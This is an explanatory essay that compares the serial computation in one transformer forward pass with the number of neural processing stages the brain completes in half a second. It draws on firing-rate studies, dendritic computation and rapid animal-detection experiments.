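# Serial computation per forward pass in large transformers, compared with neural firing rates in the human brain

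## Serial steps in a transformer and in a brain

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers, one after another, to produce each piece of text. GPT-3, described in OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers. A brain also works in steps. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to collect signals from other neurons and send its own, which limits how many neurons can act in sequence before a person answers a question. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, put the limit at about a hundred steps for tasks that take half a second, such as naming a picture.

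The closeness of the two numbers, 96 and 100, may be an accident of what people chose to count. GPT-3 goes through its 96 layers for every fragment of text it writes, while the brain's 100 steps cover a whole response, and it is far from obvious that a layer and a neural step do similar amounts of work. GPT-3's age does not weaken the comparison. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, charts the depth of openly released models and shows no significant growth over recent years.

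### Serial and parallel work

A step is serial if it cannot start until the one before it has finished. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks follow directly from the printed numbers, so ten people could fill in ten blanks at the same time. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on the one filled in before it, so only one person can work at a time. Several easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the easy ones.

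Ten people can't speed up the hard puzzle, but an enormous crowd could if each person checked a different guess at the full grid. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that a network can often be made shallower if it is made exponentially wider, which is impractical. Saying that a problem needs many serial steps therefore means that it needs them at any reasonable width. Their argument also concerns problems in general, so a particular hard-looking puzzle may have a shortcut. It rests on the widely held but unproven assumption that some problems with fast serial solutions have no fast parallel ones.

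The serial depth of a system is the number of serial steps on the longest path from its input to its output.

### The longest path through one forward pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3), which I will call the token's state.

Each layer then replaces every token's state with a new one, in two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that every position computes a query, a key and a value, and that the match between its query and the keys at other positions determines how much of each value it takes in. The feed-forward part then works on each token's state separately. A forward pass is one run of the text through all the layers, and the model produces the next token from the last token's state at the top layer.

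In models like GPT-3 a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Write $s(\ell, i)$ for the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $s(0, i)$ for the input. Then

$$s(\ell, i) = F_\ell\big(s(\ell-1, 1),\; s(\ell-1, 2),\; \dots,\; s(\ell-1, i)\big)$$

Every state on the right-hand side belongs to layer $\ell-1$, so each step along a path moves up exactly one layer. A path from the input to the top of $L$ layers therefore has $L$ steps, however long the text is.

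The example below has three layers and four tokens, A to D. The entry "B2 ← A1, B1" means that the state of token B after layer 2 depends directly on the states of A and B after layer 1.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | A3 ← A2 | B3 ← A2, B2 | C3 ← A2, B2, C2 | D3 ← A2, B2, C2, D2 |
| Layer 2 | A2 ← A1 | B2 ← A1, B1 | C2 ← A1, B1, C1 | D2 ← A1, B1, C1, D1 |
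| Layer 1 | A1 ← A0 | B1 ← A0, B0 | C1 ← A0, B0, C0 | D1 ← A0, B0, C0, D0 |
| Input | A0 | B0 | C0 | D0 |

One path to D3, the top right corner, runs A0 → B1 → B2 → D3, and another runs A0 → A1 → A2 → D3. There are 20 such routes to D3, all with three arrows. With 1,000 tokens instead of four, there are about 167 million routes to the last top state, still with three arrows each. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about circuits, which get wider with longer input but never deeper.

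A model keeps the states of earlier tokens in memory while it writes, and later tokens can build on them, but each layer can use only what lower layers computed for those earlier tokens. If something useful first appears at layer 60 of an earlier token, a later token can use it at layer 61 at the earliest, which in GPT-3 leaves 36 of the 96 layers to process it.

A transformer can follow more steps of reasoning than it has layers, because each layer can combine many facts in parallel. If a text says that Ann taught Ben, Ben taught Cleo, Cleo taught Dev, and so on, one layer could join each fact to its neighbour, the next could join those pairs into fours, and the number of facts joined would keep doubling. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) derives bounds for an idealised transformer that can only match neighbouring positions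 and identical tokens. The number of links it can follow in $L$ layers lies between the order of $2^{L-1}$ and the order of $3^{L-1}$. That is roughly 4 to 9 links for three layers. For 96 layers, even the lower figure has 29 digits, far more links than any text contains, so the layer count hardly constrains tasks that can be divided this way. However, training may not produce such an efficient procedure.

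### Writing a token starts a new pass

A model can get past this limit by generating a token and reading it back. Suppose D3 yields a new token, E. The model adds E to the end of the text and runs again, so E0 depends on D3. The path that ended at D3 now continues through column E: A0 → B1 → B2 → D3 → E0 → E1 → E2 → E3. It passes through six layers instead of three. If a model makes $T$ passes, each using the token from the previous pass, the path can be $T \times L$ layers long.

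Liu and colleagues calculate the number of serial steps for a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. The model takes 3,145,728 sequential layer steps to generate the text, but only 96 to process the same text during training, because all the tokens are available from the start and can be processed in parallel.

Chain of thought exploits this by having the model write intermediate reasoning as tokens and then read it back. The added serial depth comes from later tokens depending on earlier passes. A row of dots that the model could have received in advance adds columns to the table above but no height. More generally, He and colleagues prove that if someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that does not depend on it, the model can do no better than the best shallow circuit.

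The written token also carries much less information than the state that produces it, since 12,288 numbers at the top of the stack are reduced to a single entry from the vocabulary. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, stress that in a standard transformer this token is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. They also point out that "layer" is an imprecise unit, since each layer contains several operations in series, and counting these operations gives a much larger number.

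### Neurons, stages and recurrence

Most neurons signal to others with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and reaches at most a few hundred. At 100 Hz, spikes are 10 milliseconds apart, which is the basis for rough estimates that the brain performs ten serial steps in a tenth of a second.

The number of serial steps the brain can take in a given time depends on the length of a processing stage, which is the time one group of neurons takes to receive signals, integrate them and pass the result on. The firing rate doesn't determine this length, because a neuron further along doesn't have to wait for a second spike if the first is enough to set it off. A stage typically lasts about 10 milliseconds, so half a second has room for 50. The estimate doubles to 100 if each stage lasts 5 milliseconds, which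 fits the "few milliseconds" that Feldman and colleagues assume.

A bigger difference is that each layer acts only once in an ordinary forward pass, whereas neurons can act repeatedly. In a recurrent network, later activity feeds back into earlier parts, so the same units perform more than one step. Feldman and colleagues built a small example around the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as a cube facing one way and then, suddenly, the other. Their network has 26 units, which represent corners, lines and the two readings of the whole cube. Its 138 links are positive between compatible units and negative between competing ones. Each unit repeatedly updates its activity from its inputs and its own previous activity until one reading dominates. The same 26 units perform every step, and the number of serial steps depends on how long the network runs.

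Artificial networks for text can be recurrent too. In a recurrent neural network (RNN), a token's state also depends on the previous token's state at the same layer. This would add sideways arrows to the table, and the longest path would have six steps, three up and three to the right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count depth this way, so it grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues get a much larger figure, $96n$ steps for 96 layers and $n$ tokens, because in their count the network finishes all its layers on one token before it starts the next. For an ordinary stacked RNN, the smaller count seems right, since layer 1 can start on token B while layer 2 is still processing token A.

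A looped transformer is instead recurrent in depth. It applies the same layers several times before it emits a token, so running 60 layers twice gives a serial path of 120 layers.

### Steps per output, steps per second, work per step

Arguments about how many steps a system takes often slide between three quantities.

The number of serial steps a transformer takes per token depends on its design. GPT-3 runs each token through 96 layers, whatever the speed of the chip. A faster chip finishes the pass sooner, but it does not let a single pass solve a problem that needs more serial steps than the pass contains.

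The number of serial steps per second also depends on the hardware, which favors the machine. Feldman and colleagues observed that electronic switches are about a million times faster than neurons, but the machine's lead is much smaller for whole layers, because each layer takes a long series of switchings and the chip has to fetch the layer's weights from memory. Suppose that a model with 96 layers writes 50 tokens a second. It then computes 48,000 layers in ten seconds, while a brain gets through 1,000 to 2,000 stages of 5 to 10 milliseconds. On those assumptions, the machine is 24 to 48 times faster. A commenter in the forum thread *Don’t global clock speeds have to go down* instead applied the million-fold ratio to whole layers, and estimated that a machine could compute 10 million of them in the ten seconds a person might need to think of something.

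A count of serial steps leaves out how much work is done in each step. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or about 1.8 billion per layer, and it applies a layer's parameters to every token. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each connected to as many as thousands of others, though Feldman and colleagues estimate that one neuron sends another only a few bits at a time. I don't think we can use these figures to calculate how many neural steps equal one transformer layer.

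 A single layer might do the work of several stages on one task and less than one stage on another.

### Three claims about the comparison

The claim that the two systems have similar depth long predates GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that people recognise what they see and hear in a fraction of a second despite having slow neurons. He argued that a very small number of massively parallel steps must therefore be enough, and that a large network with 10 or 15 layers should be able to do the same. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* episode, he said that neurons fire about ten times in 100 milliseconds, so "it's also kind of like 10 layers".

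This is an argument that a solution exists. If a brain can do something in ten steps, then some network with ten layers can do it too, provided that a layer can do at least as much as a neural step. But GPT-3 doing something in 96 layers isn't evidence that a brain could do it in 96 steps, or that the two do it in the same way.

A second claim is that a single forward pass is like a human glance. In *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, Simonite quotes Sutskever on why looking is so quick: "your brain must only need a modest number of parallel computations". A pass and a glance are alike in that neither leaves time to write down a partial result and come back to it. But at 10 milliseconds a stage, 96 layers correspond to almost a second, which is long for a glance. A pass can also take in much more text than a person can. A commenter in the thread *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same*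 objected that nobody reads thousands of characters at once.

The third claim is that a shallow pass cannot amount to thought. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a similar view for much of his career. In the 2023 interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a network whose neurons fire in only one direction, and he called himself naive for having believed this.

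His description fits a single forward pass, but not a model that writes a chain of thought, because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. His claim therefore applies only to what a model can work out before it writes anything. People have a similar limit, since a brain can go through only 50 to 100 serial stages in half a second, and most of what we call thinking takes longer than that.

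## The hundred-step rule: what slow neurons allow in half a second

The estimate of 50 to 100 serial stages in half a second depends on how quickly one neuron can respond to another. Cortical neurons fire anywhere from once every several seconds to several hundred times a second, and we can't work out how many steps the brain takes from any single rate in that range. Firing rate is easily mistaken for a measure of step speed because it is given in hertz, like the clock speed of a chip.

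### How fast neurons fire

After each spike, a neuron needs about a millisecond to recover before it can fire again. This refractory period caps its firing rate at roughly 1,000 Hz.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, tested how close human neurons come to the cap. They recorded from 92 fast-spiking neurons in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most with epilepsy. Fast-spiking neurons are a common type of inhibitory cell, which means their spikes make other neurons less likely to fire. The researchers injected current in 500-millisecond pulses, raising it until the spikes became too small to count. The highest rate each cell sustained for the full half-second averaged 338 Hz and ranged from 191 to 641 Hz. The peak rate, measured over the shortest gap between two spikes, averaged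 453 Hz, or one spike every 2.2 milliseconds.

Epileptic and non-epileptic tissue gave similar results, although only 13 of the cells came from patients without epilepsy. Species and brain region made more difference. The sustained maximum was 450 Hz in monkeys and either 215 or 415 Hz in mice, depending on the brain region. Neurons also rarely fire at their maximum rate. When the same group recorded presumed fast-spiking cells in an awake monkey, only about 5% of the intervals between spikes were short enough to correspond to a rate above 363 Hz.

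Most neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, which excite other neurons and carry signals between regions. They are slower than fast-spiking cells. In *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, researchers sent trains of electrical pulses into slices of human cortex for 400 milliseconds. Pyramidal cells responded reliably to 20 pulses a second. At 50 and 100 pulses a second, they ended up firing at about the same rate as at 20, while fast-spiking cells kept pace. Blocking inhibition from other cells with a drug made the pyramidal cells fire faster, but they still fell behind, so inhibition explains only part of the limit. Pyramidal cells can fire much faster in short bursts. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) made human pyramidal cells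 fire ten spikes at 200 Hz, which takes about a twentieth of a second.

Average rates are lower still, partly because firing takes energy. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an energy budget for rat cortex. According to the review *Synapses*, they assumed a mean rate of 4 Hz and found that spikes used 47% of the energy, the resulting currents in receiving neurons 34%, and the release and recycling of chemical transmitters 6%. The other 13% went to maintaining cells at rest. Because the 4 Hz rate was assumed, the budget isn't evidence for it, but it can be used to estimate how much energy faster firing would take. If the first three uses, which make up 87% of the total, grow in proportion to the firing rate, a cortex in which every neuron fired at 338 Hz would need about 74 times as much energy.

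Peter Lennie made a similar estimate for human cortex in 2003. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* reports his figure for the net energy used by one spike as about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the chemical that cells use as fuel. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* puts the total consumption of rodent grey matter at about 2.2 billion molecules per neuron per second, which by Lennie's figure is enough for less than one spike a second. This is only a rough guide because it combines human and rodent figures. *Energetic Constraints* itself uses a far lower figure of about 119 million molecules per spike, but it counts the effects on receiving neurons separately, and they use half of the total energy. It gives mean rates of 1.5 to 4 Hz.

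Newer work has shifted much of the estimated energy use from spikes to synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering a neuron during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum, so older energy budgets overestimated how much energy spikes use. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* concludes that synapses use the most energy. High average firing rates would still require too much energy, because synapses use more when more spikes arrive.

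### Why the firing rate is not a clock

If the firing rate were the brain's clock, the number of steps in half a second would depend on which rate we picked:

| Rate taken as the clock | Time between spikes | Spikes in 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Hz, the mean rate assumed for rat cortex | 250 ms | 2 |
| 20 Hz, which human pyramidal cells follow reliably | 50 ms | 10 |
| 338 Hz, sustained maximum of human fast-spiking cells | 3.0 ms | 169 |
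| 453 Hz, the same cells over their shortest gap | 2.2 ms | 227 |

Counting serial steps from the low firing rate of a single neuron gives too few, because different neurons can fire at different times. A signal could pass through a hundred groups of neurons in half a second with each neuron firing just once.

The high rates give too many steps. A neuron that fires every 3 milliseconds can send several spikes before the first one has had its full effect on the next cell. To count serial steps, we need the length of a processing stage instead, which has three parts:

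$$t_{\text{stage}} = t_{\text{conduction}} + t_{\text{synapse}} + t_{\text{integration}}$$

Conduction is the spike travelling along the sending neuron's fibre. It can take less than a millisecond between neighbouring neurons and many milliseconds between distant regions. Crossing the synapse takes around a millisecond more. Integration is the time the receiving neuron needs to build up enough voltage to fire.

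The simplest model of integration treats the neuron as a leaky container for electric charge. Suppose a steady input begins at time zero and would eventually raise the voltage by $V_\infty$, while the neuron fires when the voltage has risen by $V_\theta$. Then

$$t_{\text{integration}} = \tau \ln\frac{V_\infty}{V_\infty - V_\theta}$$

where $\tau$, the membrane time constant, measures how slowly the voltage responds. In the human cells that Wang and colleagues recorded, it averaged 10 milliseconds. An input strong enough to reach five times the threshold would therefore set off a spike in about 2 milliseconds. One that would reach twice the threshold takes 7 milliseconds, and one that would exceed it by only 10% takes 24. If conduction and the synapse add 3 milliseconds, the strong input gives a stage of about 5 milliseconds and the moderate one a stage of about 10. A neuron already close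 to its threshold would respond faster.

This is why the usual estimates of 5 and 10 milliseconds per stage are both reasonable. It also means that a stage has no fixed duration. A clear picture may pass through the same number of stages faster than a faint one because it excites neurons more strongly.

A single spike can also carry more than one bit, because its timing matters. Suppose a neuron fires at most once during a 10-millisecond stage. If the receiving cell registers only whether a spike came, the message holds at most one bit. If the cell could also tell in which millisecond the spike came, there would be eleven possible messages (ten arrival times, or no spike), or about 3.5 bits. Feldman and colleagues thought the brain too noisy for delicate timing codes, but even 3.5 bits is within their estimate of a few bits at most.

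They concluded from that estimate that neurons can't pass complex structures to one another directly, because a few bits are far too little to describe a face or a sentence. Most of the information therefore has to lie in which neurons connect to which. Connectionism, the approach that models the mind with networks of simple units, takes its name from this idea.

### From slow neurons to parallel programs

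Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had already set out the hundred-step argument in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). David Rumelhart and James McClelland used the same constraint in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), which did much to revive neural-network models of the mind. They applied it to processes that take about a second, such as understanding a sentence, so each of their hundred steps lasts 10 milliseconds instead of 5.

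The figure of 100 steps for half a second is on the generous side even with 5-millisecond stages, because the half-second includes more than thinking. The eye or ear has to respond to the stimulus, and the muscles have to produce the answer. If $T$ is the whole response time,

$$N = \frac{T - t_{\text{in}} - t_{\text{out}}}{t_{\text{stage}}}$$

If the two ends together take 150 milliseconds, the remaining 350 milliseconds leave time for 70 stages of 5 milliseconds or 35 of 10, compared with 100 or 50 in the full half-second. The exact number hardly matters for the original argument, because the AI programs that Feldman and colleagues had in mind needed millions of steps for comparable tasks. At 5 milliseconds per step, a program of a million steps would take 83 minutes, which is 10,000 times longer than half a second.

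Feldman and colleagues also described a kind of program that would fit within a hundred steps. Someone who reads "Bob threw a ball" takes "ball" to mean a round object, but adding "for charity" changes the meaning to a dance. Their network has a unit for every meaning, and all the units are active at once, whereas a serial program might try the meanings of each word one after another. Positive and negative links connect the units, as in the Necker cube network. "For charity" strengthens the unit for the dance, which weakens the unit for the round object, which in turn weakens the unit for the sense of "threw" that needs an object to propel. This chain of effects is short, however many other words and meanings the network contains.

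They also noticed a limit on the number of neurons. Each eye sends signals through more than a million nerve cells. A network with a separate unit for every possible line between two of a million points would need about 500 billion units, more than the roughly 100 billion neurons they assumed for the whole brain. The number of neurons therefore limits how many steps the brain can save by using more of them.

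### What the rule leaves open

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the older view that the mind works by applying rules to structured symbols. They replied to the hundred-step rule that the speed of a process depends on how a brain or machine implements it. A theory of symbolic thought doesn't claim that one symbolic operation equals one firing of a neuron, or that the operations have to happen one at a time. On their view, the rule excludes a particular way of building a symbolic system out of neurons, but not the symbolic theory itself.

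The philosopher Ron Mallon makes both points in his lecture notes. He illustrates the first with a computer's print button. Pressing it looks like one step to the user, but the printer has to print one letter after another, so the number of steps depends on how much we count as one step.

Letting each operation do more helps the serial version of symbolic thought only to a limited extent. If every operation takes at least one neural stage, half a second can hold at most 50 to 100 operations in a row, however much each one does. Larger operations probably take several stages. If looking up a word takes five, only 10 to 20 look-ups fit in a row.

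The point about parallel operation is much stronger. Suppose the brain has to find the best match for a sound among a million stored words and phrases. A serial program could make nearly a million comparisons, one after another. A parallel program could compare the items in pairs, all at the same time, keep the better match from each pair, and repeat until only one is left after 20 rounds. It makes as many comparisons in total, but if each round takes one stage, it would finish in 100 to 200 milliseconds. The items could still be symbols, and the comparisons could still follow explicit rules.

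So the rule is a good argument against long serial programs whose steps take as long as a neuron's response. Connectionists had reason to favour parallel networks, but a symbolic system that does most of its work in parallel satisfies the same constraint, which makes the rule a poor argument against symbolic processing. The rule also applies only to tasks that people finish in half a second.

### How much can a neuron do in one step?

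A long serial program might still fit into a hundred stages if each neuron could carry out many operations in sequence before it fired. A million-step program would need 10,000 operations in each stage. There is no evidence that neurons do anything like that, but they do more than the simplest units in a connectionist network, which add up their inputs and respond to the total.

A standard test is the function XOR ("exclusive or"). The output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and off when both or neither are. Take a unit that fires when $w_x x + w_y y > \theta$, where $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, $w_x$ and $w_y$ are the strengths of the connections, and $\theta$ is the threshold. To compute XOR, it would have to satisfy

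$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_x > \theta, \qquad w_y > \theta, \qquad w_x + w_y \le \theta$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_x + w_y > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_x + w_y > \theta$, which contradicts the last condition. A network of such units therefore needs at least two layers to compute XOR.

Gidon and colleagues found a way a single human neuron might manage it. In slices of cortex from epilepsy and tumour patients, they placed one electrode in the cell body of a pyramidal neuron and another in a dendrite, one of the branches that receive most of its inputs. When they injected current into the dendrite, it produced its own spikes, carried by calcium. Unlike ordinary spikes, which stay the same size whatever the strength of the input, these were largest when the current just reached the threshold and shrank as it increased. On the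 average curve the team fitted, a spike at 39% above the threshold current is little more than a third of its maximum size.

A dendrite like this responds to one input and stays nearly silent for two. The team built the measured behaviour into a computer model of a neuron and gave it two groups of 25 synapses. Either group alone triggered a dendritic spike, while both together mostly suppressed it. The XOR result therefore comes from a model based on recordings from human cells. A living neuron would also have to pass the result to other neurons. In 20 of the 37 cells that the team classified, the dendritic spikes failed to trigger a spike in the cell body, so they would have sent nothing onward on their own.

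Doing more work per step may also leave time for fewer steps. In 11 of the remaining 17 cells, some of the resulting spikes came 22 to 117 milliseconds after the dendritic one, with an average delay of 54 milliseconds. If every stage included a delay like that, half a second would have room for about eight stages. In a news article reposted by ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, said that they still lacked information on how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

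### One neuron and a network of seven layers

The best-known estimate of a neuron's complexity comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell in rat cortex, including its branches and membrane channels. They fed it random patterns of incoming spikes and trained artificial networks to find out how large a network had to be to predict, for each millisecond, whether the simulated cell would fire.

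They first tried the method on a simple model neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total fade and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit (one unit between input and output) imitated it almost perfectly. For the detailed cell, they got a good fit only with a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels. Given a millisecond with a spike and one without, this network would rank the one with the spike higher about 99% of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an account from the brain research centre where the team worked, equates this to 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron.

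Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels that let more current through when the voltage around them is already high. The effect of an input therefore depends on activity at nearby synapses, and can last for tens of milliseconds. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had on the full cell.

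They also simulated a single branch with nine synapses. The branch responded differently depending on whether the synapses became active from the tip inwards or in the opposite order. Four hidden units in one layer were enough to reproduce this. The simulation is an example of how a neuron can use the timing of spikes as well as their number.

Beniaguev and colleagues concluded that cortical networks are deeper than their wiring suggests. But the depth of a network that imitates a neuron isn't a count of the steps the neuron performs in sequence. So we shouldn't multiply that network's seven layers by 50 to 100 stages to get 350 to 700 steps in half a second, which would make the brain several times deeper than GPT-3.

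Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, since their training might have missed a smaller network. Their results leave some room for this. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their network already comes close to its best performance with four layers.

The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron also depends on what the imitation is built from. A computer may need thousands of sequential arithmetic operations to work out where a thrown ball will land, but the ball doesn't carry out those operations. Similarly, the seven-layer network recomputes its prediction from a stretch of past input every millisecond, whereas the neuron's voltages and channels already carry the effects of earlier inputs.

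*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model neuron with internal memories that fade at different speeds and a small network that updates them at each moment. A version with a few thousand parameters accurately matched the spikes of a detailed simulation of the same type of cell, while the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. That a different design can work with so many fewer parameters suggests that the seven-layer network's depth doesn't measure the neuron's own serial steps.

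Counting physical events would give a smaller number. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel modelled a pyramidal cell as a two-layer network in which each branch combines its own inputs, then the cell body combines the branches' outputs. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in Human Layer 2/3 Neurons*, a commentary from Poirazi's laboratory on dendrites.gr, treats the XOR result as a further development of this idea. The two layers are two serial steps, but both happen before the neuron fires, within the 5 or 10 milliseconds already counted for a stage. They therefore add to the work done in half a second without adding stages.

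Networks trained to imitate neurons are still useful for comparing neurons with each other. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* trained networks of the same width on simulated human and rat cells. At every depth, the networks predicted the human cell less accurately. This suggests that human neurons respond to their inputs in more complicated ways, partly because of their larger dendritic trees. It doesn't show that they take more steps, and the simulations may miss some differences between human and rat cells.

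A network with many simple neurons might do just as well as one with fewer complicated neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) separates the effects of neuron complexity and neuron number in networks of leaky-memory neurons. It either gives each neuron more memory units while keeping the number of neurons fixed, or adds neurons without making any of them more complex. In most of the comparisons, each neuron keeps the same number of synapses, so a difference in performance can't simply come from extra connections. Such experiments directly measure how much a network gains from more computation per step, whereas the depth of a network needed to imitate a neuron doesn't measure that gain.

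Transformer layers and neurons may also differ in which parts can learn. A transformer layer can compute XOR too, because its feed-forward part has a hidden layer, and training can adjust the weights on both sides of it. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning in a neuron changes only the strengths of its incoming synapses. The deeper layers of their network that imitates a neuron would then stay fixed, because they represent the cell's shape and membrane. So even if a neuron were equivalent to seven layers, it could learn only a small part of what a seven-layer network can learn when all its weights are trainable.

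## Recognising an animal in a photograph within 150 milliseconds

The hundred-step rule gives only a loose limit, because part of the half-second goes into moving a hand or speaking. To avoid relying on response times alone, Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot also measured brain activity in *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996). They showed people each photograph for 20 milliseconds and asked them to release a button if it contained an animal and keep holding the button if it didn't. Nobody had seen the photographs before.

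People in the experiment recognised animals in photographs with about 92% accuracy and reaction times as short as 390 milliseconds, according to *Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images, with and without Conscious Awareness*. Other accounts put the accuracy at 94%. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* reports that the earliest responses took less than 300 milliseconds.

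Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded voltages from the brain. A single trial is too noisy to interpret, so the researchers averaged the trials with an animal and the trials without one separately, giving an event-related potential (ERP) for each. About 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the average voltage over the front of the head became more negative on trials without an animal than on trials with one. Thorpe and his colleagues concluded that the visual processing needed for the task can take less than 150 milliseconds.

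### What the brain has worked out by then

By 150 milliseconds, some part of the brain responds differently to pictures with and without animals, but recognition may not be complete. The average responses to the two kinds of picture start to differ once the brain has sorted enough of the pictures, so harder ones may take longer. The task also only requires detecting an animal, and someone who has done that may not know yet whether it is a dog or a wolf.

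The signal might reflect colour or texture instead, since photographs of animals could differ from other photographs in these ways, and such a difference would also show up in the averages. Rufin VanRullen describes a test of this in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*. People looked for animals in one block of trials and for vehicles in the next, so the same photograph of a dog was a target in one block and a non-target in the other. Comparing the brain's responses to the same pictures in the two roles removes any effect of their colours and textures.

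VanRullen and Thorpe found that differences as early as 75 to 80 milliseconds did not depend on the task, so they attributed them to the pictures themselves. They thought only the later differences, at around 150 milliseconds, reflected categories. *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored* reports a similar pattern with new pictures and different equipment, including a difference between birds and other animals from about 125 milliseconds.

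The later signal appears even when people aren't looking for animals. In *Briefly Flashed Scenes Can Be Stored in Long-Term Memory*, people judged whether they had seen a picture before. Their brain responses to animal and non-animal pictures still began to differ at around 150 milliseconds, and the difference became statistically significant at around 170. So the brain seems to sort pictures this way automatically, and we can't use the ERP to determine when a person decides to act on the result.

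Eye movements suggest that some of the information is available even earlier. When people see two photographs side by side and have to look at the one with an animal, correct eye movements start to outnumber wrong ones at 120 milliseconds, compared with about 260 for hand responses. Since the eye muscles also need time to respond, the brain must have found some of the animals well before 120 milliseconds. The 120-millisecond figure applies only to the fastest responses, as the average eye movement starts at 228 milliseconds.

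Using eye movements, Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues (2012) found in *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* that people could pick out an animal before they could pick out the type of scene. This is hard to explain if their speed comes from guessing based on the overall look of the scene, such as expecting a deer in a forest more than in a kitchen.

Practice doesn't seem to shorten the process. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new photographs as fast as the familiar ones. They inferred that the visual system can't reduce the number of stages it goes through.

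### From the eye to the temporal cortex

The route that matters most here is the ventral stream. Signals leave the retina at the back of the eye and pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1). From there they go through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some neurons respond to whole objects such as faces. Thorpe and Gautrais give approximate times at which neurons in the primate brain first respond, treating the back and front parts of IT as separate areas:

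| Area | First response after the picture appears |
|---|---|
| LGN | 30–50 ms |
| V1 | 40–60 ms |
| V2 | 50–70 ms |
| V4 | 60–80 ms |
| Posterior IT | 70–90 ms |
| Anterior IT | 80–100 ms |

Each area starts about 10 milliseconds after the one before it. In 1989, Thorpe and Michel Imbert had concluded from similar data that each layer of neurons has not much more than 10 milliseconds to process a signal, which at the usual firing rates is time for about one spike per neuron. Some neurons in the temporal cortex respond selectively to faces or food 100 to 150 milliseconds after a picture appears, and a signal has to cross about ten layers to reach them, counting from the light-sensitive cells in the eye.

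A signal passes through more layers of neurons than areas because it usually crosses more than one neuron within an area. If it crosses two, the 10 milliseconds between areas leave about 5 milliseconds for each neuron. Thorpe and Gautrais estimate that each cortical stage has 5 to 10 milliseconds to compute, after allowing for the slow fibres within the cortex, which carry signals at less than a metre per second.

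The same figures limit how many stages can come before the ERP signal. The LGN starts to respond at about 40 milliseconds, which leaves 110 of the 150:

$$N = \frac{150 - 40}{10} = 11 \qquad \text{or} \qquad N = \frac{150 - 40}{5} = 22$$

This mixes human and monkey data. Human brains are larger, and signals may take longer to cross them, so the number in people could be lower.

Not all of these stages are needed to reach IT. Neurons in its front part start responding at about 90 milliseconds, so another 60 pass before the ERPs diverge. In that time, IT could pass its results on to the frontal cortex, or signals could go back to earlier areas and return. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* gives a delay of as little as 10 milliseconds before feedback affects the area below. Recognition within 150 milliseconds therefore doesn't show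 that signals travel in only one direction.

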